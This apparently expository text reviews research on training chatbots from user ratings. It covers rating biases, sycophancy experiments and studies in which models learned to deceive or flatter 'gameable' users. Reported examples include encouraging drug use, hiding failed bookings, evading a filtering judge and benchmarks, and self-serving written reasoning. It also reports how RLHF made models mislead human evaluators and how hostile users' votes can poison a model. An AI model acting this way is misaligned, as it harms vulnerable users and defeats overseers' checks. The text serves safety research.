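Some errors in user ratings are random, such as a slip of the thumb, and these average out as ratings accumulate. Other errors consistently push ratings in one direction, so more data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. If programmers tend to accept code with a certain kind of hidden fault, for example, collecting more of their reactions will not reveal the fault. Much of the disagreement over user feedback is about which of its errors are random.

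### Who reacts and who stays silent

*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions with a widely used Chinese AI assistant, from users who had volunteered their logs. Those users clicked "dislike" only 65 times, but they repeated a question 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times, or about 230 repeats and rephrasings for every dislike. Approval can be just as rare. Users put hearts on 0.1% of Meta's messages.

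Scarcity alone would only make feedback slow to collect. The bigger problem is that pleased and displeased users may not be equally likely to rate. Suppose a share $s$ of users like an answer, that those who like it rate it with probability $p_+$, and that the rest rate it with probability $p_-$. The share of thumbs-up among the ratings is then

$$\frac{s\,p_+}{s\,p_+ + (1-s)\,p_-}$$

Suppose 80% of users like an answer, and one in 1,000 of them gives a thumbs-up, while one in 100 of the other users gives a thumbs-down. Only 29% of the ratings are positive. This does no harm if a developer only compares answers and those two rates are the same for every answer. But suppose the same 80% like a second answer, and its warmer tone leads twice as many of them to give a thumbs-up. Then 44% of its ratings are positive, and training would favour it even though no more people liked it.

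Users who react also have unusual purposes. Liu and colleagues measured the toxicity of prompts in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. When they read these prompts, they found users praising models for going along with improper requests. Many of the prompts that led to praise in LMSYS, which comes from a site where visitors try out models, were jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. The users gave praise to encourage more such answers, and a model trained on it would learn to comply. Complaints seem less affected by this problem. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere, so users were mostly complaining about poor answers.

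The mix of raters can also change. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations that might undermine a user's own judgement became more common among them, rising sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time and may be part of the cause. But as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people have a reason to report them, so personal conversations make up more of the rated ones. When its ratings shift, a company can't easily tell whether the cause is a change in the model or in who is rating it.

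A user's silence is even harder to interpret. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of conversations ended immediately after a poor attempt to fix the problem. When a user stops replying, the record looks the same whether they gave up or had their problem solved.

Few users click to rate an answer, so companies can try to use implicit signals as well, but each of these involves a guess. People may share an answer because they like it or because they want to complain about it. Hong and colleagues also count a user as skimming, and therefore dissatisfied, if the next message arrives within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per character of the answer. When an answer is longer than 200 characters, any reply within 30 seconds meets both conditions, and answers in their test set averaged around 800. The rule can therefore flag someone who found the one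 fact they needed in the first line. A language model checks the flagged cases, which should remove some mistakes. But the researchers set the thresholds by looking at skimming that came before an explicit dislike, so the implicit signal still reflects the habits of the few people who click.

### Can a model learn from complaints?

A typed complaint carries more information than a click, because it often explains what was wrong. Researchers disagree about whether training can use this extra information.

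The first difficulty is finding the complaints. The language model that Liu and colleagues used missed most of them, and human readers judged only 61% of the messages it flagged to be feedback. The readers agreed with each other well but not perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 on whether a message was feedback and 0.60 on which kind.

To test training, Liu and colleagues took 20,000 conversations in which a user had complained. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write new answers to the original requests. In one version it saw the complaint, and in another it started from scratch. For comparison, it also wrote fresh answers to requests from 20,000 randomly chosen conversations. The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set. GPT-4 marked the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 questions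 from WildBench, which come from real users and are about five times as long. These are the scores for training on WildChat:

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
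| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Much of the improvement, especially for Mistral, comes from imitating GPT-4o-mini, so the last two rows are the ones to compare. Using the complaint raised scores on the short questions but lowered them on the long ones, where Vicuna ended up worse than before training. The pattern was similar with LMSYS data, except that the complaints didn't improve Mistral's score on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues also tried KTO, which uses only whether feedback was positive or negative. It lowered Vicuna's WildBench score to 24.3 with WildChat data and to 21.3 with LMSYS data.

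Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, and that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes when it should follow the request. An earlier workshop version of the study, *Implicit User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, also reports that the usefulness of feedback depends largely on the quality of the user's first prompt. Liu and colleagues trained on complaints that most users would share as well as complaints that reflect one user's preference. If a user asks for a chart and then asks for a label on its vertical axis, a model trained on the corrected answer will label axes without being asked, which most people will want. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, the same training pushes the model towards giving vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

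Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered out cases like the pasta one, but they mainly argue that the automated judges in earlier studies were at fault. To test this on cases where the right answer was known, they had a language model plant small errors in strong answers to 500 difficult prompts. One example removes a condition from a database command, so that the command deletes every account instead of only the inactive ones. A large model fixed the error 95.6% of the time when told how, and 86.3% of the time without help. A small model's success rate rose from 42.7% to 77.9% with help. Yet when an automated judge compared the large model's two revisions, it preferred the unaided one 37.8% of the time and the aided one 27.2%, and called the rest ties. Even when only the aided revision had fixed the error, the judge picked it 54.6% of the time.

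A model that misses an error as an editor is also more likely to miss it as a judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had the large model judge the small model's revisions in cases where only the aided revision was right. The large model chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error alone, but only 72.2% when it had needed feedback itself. UXBench gives some independent support. Hong and colleagues asked 26 models to predict whether users had reacted well or badly to an answer, and all 26 leaned towards "well". The best, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 75.3% of the time overall but caught only 61.5% of the bad reactions. Some of those reactions were probably noise that no judge could have predicted.

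However, this doesn't overturn the training results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model, and only expect that complaints would also help in training. Liu and colleagues tested whether a trained model does better on other people's questions, which is what a company needs. Errors by GPT-4, the judge, may account for part of the loss on WildBench, since it could have recognised improvements on easy questions and missed them on hard ones. But if it had only missed improvements, it would have scored the two versions of Mistral about equally. To produce the whole drop from 51.7 to 31.8, it would have had to mark good answers down heavily. The evidence for such a strong bias comes mainly from real conversations, where the check on which revision had fixed the problem was unreliable. Human readers couldn't determine whether GPT-4 was biased either, because they found the long answers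 too hard to compare in detail.

It seems that complaints contain real information, but that nobody has yet shown how to train on it reliably. A better test would be to train models with and without the complaints, then compare them on tasks where a program can check the answer.

The dispute is also about specific complaints, and vaguer feedback helps less. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this on planted errors. Full instructions raised the large model's success rate by about 9 percentage points and the small model's by 32, while just telling the models that something was wrong raised it by 3 and 10 points. A thumbs-down gives no more information than that, so by this measure it is about a third as useful as full instructions. Real users also give less helpful feedback than simulated ones. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), a language model rated the feedback in training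 logs for relevance, diagnosis, specificity and usefulness for making a change. Simulated feedback was denser and more usable, and 97% of tasks in MemoryBench, a dataset built with it, had feedback that met all four criteria.

### When people approve of answers that harm them

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and co-authors argued that human feedback can encourage sycophancy, which casts doubt on the assumption made so far that users can recognize a good answer. More recent studies examine how sycophantic answers affect the people who approve of them.

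Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two (804 and 801 participants), people imagined themselves in a personal conflict described on an online forum, whose readers had judged the person who posted it to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot set up either to endorse or to disapprove of their behaviour.

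In the live chats, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers about 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of coming back 13% higher. The imagined conflicts produced larger changes in judgement. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering one.

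Because the researchers assigned people to the two chatbots at random, the higher ratings must come from the sycophancy and not from the kind of person who seeks it out. The evidence of harm is less clear, at least for the live chats, because nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts, as readers had judged the imagined ones. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in their preprint that they deliberately asked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts. Some participants were presumably in the right, and being less willing to apologise may not have harmed them.

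The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The experiments show that people prefer being told they are right to being told they are wrong, but not whether they prefer a flattering answer to the balanced one a well-designed assistant would usually give.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for similar patterns in ordinary use by having a language model screen 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could lead someone to believe false things, adopt value judgements that are not their own, or act against their own values. In one common pattern, users asked for the exact words to send to a partner and appeared to send them unchanged. The most common severe problem, distorted beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Disempowerment potential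 of some kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

For each of the three kinds of distortion, rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Some of this gap may come from the subject matter. If people rate a chat about their marriage more generously than a failed attempt to fix their code, personal conversations will look better than average whatever the assistant does.

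Ratings also depend on when users give them. According to The Decoder, approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on the assistant's value judgements or scripts. Some who had sent a message it drafted came back to say "it wasn't me". Users who had acted on false beliefs they had adopted mostly still held them, so they had no reason to regret their ratings. Regret was visible in the study only when a user expressed it in the same conversation. Someone who realises a month later that the message was a mistake is unlikely to go back and change a thumbs-up.

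Hiring annotators does not automatically solve this. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested a reward model that developers had trained to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers. On a set of artificial prompts, it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

### Why a rating can mislead

These cases involve three different problems, and the same thumbs-up can hide any of them.

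The user may be mistaken. Someone who doesn't know the database language will be pleased with a tidy command and won't notice that it deletes every account. Many people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues seem to have made a subtler mistake. They often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they apparently thought they were getting an impartial opinion. Better information would change ratings like these, which is why some researchers propose asking users to rate answers again once they have seen the results.

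A user may also want something that harms them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues describe people who asked the assistant whether to shower or eat first and became distressed at the thought of losing access to it. These users may know what the assistant is doing and still give it a thumbs-up. Asking them to rate the answer again later helps only if they come to see the dependence as a problem, and some never do.

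In other cases the user is right and the developer has overlooked something. Wordiness was the most common fault in the answers that UXBench's users reacted badly to. Hong and colleagues think that language models are poor at predicting bad reactions partly because they are better at detecting factual errors than tedious or insensitive replies. Users who want shorter answers, a friendlier tone or a good role-play partner understand their own interests, and a developer who treats their ratings as errors will build a worse product.

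A log of ratings doesn't show whether a user was mistaken, has an unusual but reasonable preference, or wants something harmful. One test is whether the user would stand by the rating after learning what the answer got wrong and what happened as a result. A mistaken user would withdraw it, while a user who just likes short answers would not. But a user who wants something harmful might also stand by it, so the test can't separate harmful preferences from unusual but reasonable ones. Separating them requires a judgement about what is good for the user, and many people would rather a company didn't make that judgement.

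### Is it paternalistic to discount ratings?

Adults are entitled to decide what they like. On this view, a company that discounts their ratings replaces their taste with its own, and it has no special claim to know better. Sharma, McCain and colleagues share some of this worry, writing that an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs, even with good intentions. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself, and they accept that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer. Cheng and colleagues compared models with people on an American forum, whose idea of bad behaviour others may not share. They state in their preprint that they are not trying to define how a model should ideally behave.

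One reply is that a user who rates an answer is judging that answer, not deciding how the model should treat everyone. The user already has the answer, so they lose nothing if developers leave the rating out of training. Training on it changes the answers other people get, including people who would have rated the original differently. When a user asks for advice about a quarrel, the answer also affects the other person in it, who never spoke to the chatbot and may now be less likely to get an apology.

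A user who asks whether they behaved badly, and gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up because they believe it is impartial, has not chosen flattery. Training the model to give a candid assessment respects their request better than training it on the thumbs-up does.

This reply is much weaker when users know what they want. If someone says they have had a terrible day and would like encouragement, a lecture about the other person's point of view is the paternalism that critics have in mind. A company can give that person encouragement without making it the default for everyone. Sharma, McCain and colleagues argue that in an acute crisis, immediate safety should come before the user's empowerment. That is paternalistic, but most people would expect it of a friend.

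A company that trains on whatever users approve of is still making a judgement, namely that approval in the moment is what counts. It also has a commercial reason to make that judgement, since flattered users are more willing to return. It is probably better to trust ratings on matters where the user is the authority, such as length and tone, and to look for other evidence on whether a claim is true or a plan is sound. Han and colleagues reached a similar view of heart reactions at Meta. Cheng and colleagues provide some reason to think that these two kinds of matter can be separated. In their first experiment, sycophantic replies distorted people's judgement by about the same amount whether the style was warm or machine-like. A model could therefore learn from its users to be friendlier without also learning to agree with them, provided that the training signal distinguishes friendliness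 from agreement.

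## Can training for approval teach a model to manipulate its users?

Ratings can be misleading even when the model has done nothing to distort them, but an answer can also influence the person rating it by reassuring them, flattering them, or leaving out a fact that would have annoyed them. A model trained on ratings can therefore earn more reward either by giving better answers or by changing how people react to its answers.

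Training can favour the second way because reward depends on a person's reaction, which the model's words help to cause. The reward doesn't record why an answer did well, so a thumbs-up reinforces a comforting lie as strongly as a correct answer. If the model happens to try influencing the user during training, and this gets more reward than answering well, the model will do it more often. It need not intend to manipulate anyone, just as Meta's chat model needed no plan to collect hearts by saying goodbye.

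Either condition can fail. Honest answers may earn more approval than manipulative ones, or earlier safety training may have made manipulative answers so unlikely that the model never tries one. An incentive to manipulate may therefore not lead to manipulation, and only experiments can show how often it does.

### When the reward depends on the user's state of mind

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the reward function stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it depend on the person's cognitive state, meaning their preferences, beliefs and emotions. With $h_t$ for that state at step $t$, $s_t$ for the situation and $a_t$ for the model's action, the total reward over $H$ steps is

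$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{h_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad (s_{t+1}, h_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid s_t, h_t, a_t)$$

The second expression says that each action changes both the situation and the person who will judge the next action.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob values this at −100 at first, but at +100 once he believes the theories. After one showing, the total reward is 100 lower than if the system had left him alone; after two it is equal, and after three it is 100 higher. A system that maximises total reward over three or more steps will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though at the start he would have wanted it never to show him the theories.

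The incentive to manipulate people is stronger when they rate an answer only after reading it. If the converted Bob rates the whole exchange, the reward leaves out the initial −100, and a single step is enough for converting him to increase the model's reward. Carroll and colleagues think that standard training on human judgements resembles this case, because people judge answers in retrospect. A model could then win approval by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

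Their baseline for defining influence is how the person's state would have developed if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it makes the person's state develop differently from that baseline. A good maths tutor meets this definition too, and the same numbers as in Bob's case can describe influence that most people would welcome. The mathematics can therefore identify an incentive to influence people, but deciding which influence counts as manipulation takes a separate judgement.

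Training only on immediate reactions rules out influence that takes many steps, but not clickbait, which raises engagement now and erodes trust later. A system with a longer horizon can learn that clickbait eventually loses users, but it also has time to benefit from changing Bob's preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple case with a single irreversible change of preferences. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a long enough horizon always makes the influence optimal. They also compare eight possible training objectives and find that each either leaves some incentive for harmful influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

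### How choosing between versions can add an incentive

Even if a model is trained only on users' immediate reactions, the way a company chooses between models can reward slower influence on users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems whose behaviour changes the data they later receive. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. The paper calls an incentive to change the data in this way "hidden" if the learning algorithm behaves as though it did not exist, and "revealed" if the algorithm would learn to act on it with enough training.

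In one of their tests, a learner plays a game against its past self. Cooperating loses the learner 0.5 points now and gains it 1 point at the next step, so a learner trained only on immediate reward should never cooperate. With a standard algorithm, it almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now cooperated, especially in large populations, although the reward was the same as before. Selection had favoured learners whose past cooperation was raising their current reward. Q-learning, another simple algorithm, kept cooperating in three of five runs without such selection.

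Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and drove away some types of user faster. The researchers had built both kinds of change into the simulation, so the result shows only that selection can increase them.

A company does something similar when it trains several candidate chatbots on immediate reactions and releases the one that brings the most users back. Meta, for instance, compared versions of its character chatbot in seven-day tests. Choosing this way can favour influence that takes a week to have an effect, even if no training example spans more than one reply. The pressure is probably weak when there are only a few candidates, and a chatbot is very different from a toy game. But training on immediate reactions doesn't guarantee that the whole process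 selects only for immediate effects.

### Why a small minority can be enough

A model trained for approval may learn to lie to some users, even though most people don't want a chatbot to lie to them. A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 2% of users are "gameable", meaning that harmful answers can lead them to give positive feedback. The figures below are the chances of a thumbs-up.

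| Policy | Other users (98%) | Gameable users (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.692 |
| Flatters everyone | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.410 |
| Flatters only gameable users | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.704 |

Flattering everyone would be a disaster for the company, and its tests would show this at once. Flattering only the gameable users scores just 0.012 higher than honesty. In an A/B test with about 12,000 ratings in each group, that gap would be about two standard errors. A large test could detect the change, but it would look like a small improvement. The problem would be visible only if someone looked at the gameable 2% separately.

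Making the minority of gameable users smaller doesn't change which policy scores highest, because flattery still scores 0.6 higher than honesty in a conversation with one of them. The model would have fewer examples to learn from, which may protect a small product but not a large one. At ChatGPT's size in April 2025, 2% of weekly users would be 10 million people, and even 0.02% would be 100,000.

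The model doesn't have to identify these users reliably either. If it is uncertain, and $p$ is the chance that the user is gameable, flattery pays when

$$0.9p + 0.4(1-p) > 0.3p + 0.7(1-p)$$

which simplifies to $p > 1/3$. Starting from 2%, a cue that is about 25 times as common among gameable users would raise $p$ that far. At this threshold, two out of three people who get the flattering answer are not gameable at all, so targeting can also harm people outside the target group.

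### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether training would produce such a policy. They built four settings in which a model might engage in "feedback gaming", their term for getting good ratings by influencing or misleading the person who gives them.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user describes a harmful urge, such as drinking or theft, and hopes for encouragement | To encourage it |
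| Booking | A booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on actions | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as gambling | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | The question reveals the user's politics | To agree, even with extreme views |

A language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations. In each round, the chatbot answered a fresh sample of them. Another language model, told to take the user's point of view, rated the answers from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these labels with KTO, then started the next round with the updated model. They continued until the ratings stopped rising and examined the checkpoint with the highest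 ratings, as a company probably would.

Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. KTO, as they used it, can only reinforce what the model happens to produce and has no special way of searching for new behaviour. Even so, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asks whether to take medicine from work and sell it. The trained model calls the plan clever and advises her to watch the inventory so that nobody notices. Three Gemma-2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

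At this stage every simulated user was gameable. That assumption is reasonable for booking, where no user can see the error, but not for therapy, where many people would value a hard truth. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. They gave the chatbot notes that described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on its advice, and the others as independent. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the rest appropriate advice. The researchers saw little sign of the effect weakening as they made the gameable group smaller.

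The word "gullible" makes the task look easy, so they tried other cues in groups where half the users were gameable:

- With no notes and only subtle differences between the users' messages, the model struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but had no trouble after two.
- With identical opening messages, it had to learn about users from their later replies. Its behaviour was harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.
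- When the only difference was a favourite colour, it learned to treat people who liked red as gameable and people who liked blue as not. It learned this faster than it had with the descriptions of gullible users, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful.

The colour result matters most for real products. The model only needed to recognise something that went along with favourable ratings for harmful answers, not vulnerability itself. In a real product, that could be a writing style or a detail saved from an earlier chat. The 20% is also an example of the misidentification that the calculation predicts, but because half the users were gameable, it is probably a poor guide to how often misidentification would happen if only 2% were.

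### Why the benchmarks missed it

Williams and colleagues then ran their trained models through public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. One sycophancy test uses quiz questions to measure whether accuracy changes when the user suggests an answer. Another measures whether a model praises an argument or poem more when the user says they like it. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference from the original model.

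The harmful habits carried over to topics that the researchers had held back from training, and sometimes to quite different tasks. The model trained to give advice on risky actions, for instance, also lied about bookings. The tests therefore more likely missed the behaviour because they lacked the cues that set it off than because the models had learned something too narrow to show up elsewhere. If no test prompt looks as though it comes from a gameable user, adding more prompts of the same kind won't help. Even if 2% of the prompts contained the cue and the model gave a harmful answer to every one, the average rate of harm would rise by only two percentage points.

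Another language model could recognise the blatantly harmful answers in the therapy and political conversations, but it often missed the subtler ones in the other two settings. This check also requires conversations like those used in training, which the company has but outside testers usually don't.

### What the models wrote as their reasons

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers sometimes read it for signs of trouble. Williams and colleagues trained a therapy model without written reasoning, with 10% of its users gameable, and asked it to write out its reasoning only after training. They gave it two versions of the same man, differing only in his character traits. In both, he had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier and was afraid of falling asleep at work.

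For the independent version, the model wrote that it should warn him about relapse and help him find other ways to cope. For the dependent version, it wrote that the drug was the only way to keep his job and that it should validate his beliefs so he would keep coming back. It then told him to take the drug. Yet when the researchers asked whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, the model said no.

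The model nearly always explained harmful advice as being for the user's own good, even if that meant misreading the facts it had, and it rarely gave openly malicious reasons. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding reasons for what one already wants to do. If it happens in deployed models, a developer who searches their reasoning for bad intentions may find mostly intentions to help the user.

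The transcripts are weak evidence of what caused the behaviour. The researchers obtained them with what they call a very extreme prompt, which told the model to keep asking itself why it had its goals. Earlier research has also found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer. But the comparison between the two versions of the man doesn't depend on that reasoning being accurate. It shows that changing the description of his character was enough to change the advice.

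### Two attempted repairs

The researchers first tried adding general safety training. In every round, they mixed in examples from two public datasets of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only a little. The models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, however, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the safety training had worked. One likely reason harmful behaviour persisted is that the safety examples, like the tests, lacked the cues that marked out gameable users, so the models could learn to be harmless in general while still behaving harmfully towards those users.

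The researchers also tried having another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. Three versions of this filter gave the judge either a simple instruction, a longer list of principles or a five-point scale of harm. A fourth used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently best, and the versions' benefits didn't add up when combined.

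In the booking setting, filtering changed how the model manipulated users. The judge caught false claims that a booking had succeeded, so the model stopped making them and learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users may never discover that a software error was behind that question, whereas they will eventually find out that a ticket doesn't exist. The judge missed this tactic even though it was shown the failed booking and its instructions gave hiding such errors as an example of deception.

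In the therapy and political settings, the conversations the judge let through were far less harmful than average, but the model trained on them still became harmful. A plausible explanation is that, even with the worst conversations removed, users' approval still favored slightly worse answers among the rest. Suppose two acceptable answers both advise a smoker to quit, but one adds that a stressful week is an understandable reason to wait. If gameable users consistently prefer that answer, training makes the model more permissive in general, and this can lead it to give answers the judge would reject.

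### Have models misled real people?

The simulated users were language models, so experiments with people are an important check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with either a reward model specific to the task or a general one trained on votes from the website Chatbot Arena. They then paid 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the answers, allowing three minutes for each. In the programming task, the researchers rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two simplest available tests, which stood in for the simple checks people tend to write. Ten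 students then had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

| | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
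| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly increased how often the answers were correct. The reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more persuasive evidence. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed more thorough ones. The evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues instead trained the model on whether its answers were actually correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

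Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems. In the reading task, the reward model was never given the passage, so it could not check an argument against the text. The model in training got only the beginning of the passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, that was too little to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases. In the replication, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

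They then re-ran the version with the general reward, but used a newer model, asked it to reason before answering and supplied the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text. But when they used the newer model with the text still missing, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result may therefore also have depended on the older model or on the lack of written reasoning.

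Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human study. Their case against the programming result is weaker because the code cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. The original researchers replied that they had withheld information deliberately, since busy people can't check long texts either, but their paper had not mentioned this. Carroll also co-led the simulated-user experiments. The critics explicitly accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute that this study shows how strongly the incentive acts in ordinary training with annotators.

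When applied to user feedback, the two results are more compatible than the dispute suggests. In the original reading task, neither the model nor the judge had the facts, so training could improve little except persuasiveness. Once both had the passage, answering correctly became a good way to earn reward. Withholding the passage is a serious flaw in a test of well-run annotation, but it represents the situation of many users fairly well. Someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness or contract is often in the same position as the judge without the passage.

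### Would this happen in a real product?

The simulated-user study shows that a common training method can teach a model to find and exploit gameable users, if such users exist and the model can recognise them. It can't show how common they are. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their settings are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and in the advice setting, users who take the harmful action have a good experience and may rate the chatbot more highly. They argue that a small minority of gameable users is enough for a model to learn to exploit them.

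Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that users gave high ratings to Claude conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or values, which is some independent evidence that this minority exists. The researchers did not test whether training on those ratings would make a model exploit such users.

Real feedback is also much sparser and noisier. The simulation rated every conversation and labelled the highest- and lowest-rated ones, whereas real users rarely rate anything. Noise makes a model slower to learn a weak pattern, though having many users speeds this up. The simulated chatbot was also trained on approval alone, apart from KTO's pull towards the previous model and the safety data in some runs. Companies usually combine approval with other rewards. In the invented example, a second reward that penalised flattery by more than 0.6 in conversations with gameable users would remove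 the incentive. But it would have to detect the harm in those particular conversations, and GPT-4o-mini had trouble with the subtler cases.

The models were small and date from 2024. Larger models may have safety training that is harder to undo, so they may try harmful answers too rarely for training to reinforce them. But they are also better at inferring what a person is like from a few messages, which could make manipulation easier to learn. The largest Gemma-2 model tested had 27 billion parameters, so the results don't show which effect would be stronger in larger models.

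The experiments provide little evidence that chatbots learn to manipulate people slowly, changing them over weeks. When Williams and colleagues trained models over conversations of up to ten steps, the training was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two steps. They think better methods would make long-term manipulation more effective. This is consistent with the theory of Carroll and colleagues, but it is still a prediction.

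They did not test real users because repeated deployment would have been expensive and, in settings such as therapy, possibly unethical. They note that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from companion apps, which were among the few products then publicly known to optimise for user feedback. Without the companies' training data, this only suggests that the optimisation contributed to the behaviour. Companion apps may also attract more vulnerable users, or have weaker safeguards for other reasons.

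The ChatGPT update of April 2025 came closer to flattering everyone. So many users noticed the change that OpenAI began to reverse it within days. A model that flattered only the people who welcomed it would draw fewer complaints, because the users best placed to notice the flattery would be the ones giving it a thumbs-up.

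## Can a few hostile users change the model that everyone gets?

Even honest ratings can teach a model bad behavior, and some users don't rate honestly. A saboteur would have to be hired to become an annotator, but anyone can open a chatbot account and start rating. The company trains the model on everyone's pooled ratings, and the updated model serves all users, including those who have never rated anything. Researchers use the term "data poisoning" for supplying training data or ratings in order to make a model behave badly.

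Because few users rate anything, one persistent person can supply a noticeable share of the ratings. If users react to one message in a thousand, as they did with hearts at Meta, a product with a million messages a day collects 1,000 ratings a day. Someone who submits another 100 that day would supply 9% of the total.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) tests three common reasons for thinking that training on user feedback is fairly safe. The first is that many honest ratings should outweigh a few hostile ones. The second is that training on preferences seemed to change a model's tone and manners but not its knowledge. The third is that users can rate only what the model writes, so they can't add answers of their own to the training data.

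### An attack with prompts and votes

Hilel and colleagues assumed an attacker with ordinary user access, who could type prompts and vote on the answers but could not write the answers or alter the training process directly. The attack therefore works only if prompts can sometimes get the model to produce the unwanted statement. The researchers mixed the attacker's votes with ordinary feedback, trained small open models on the mixture using KTO, and questioned the updated models without the attacker's prompts.

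In the standard setup, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were hostile. The researchers mostly measured the attack's success with a forced choice between a correct option and the attacker's option, but they also tried open-ended questions.

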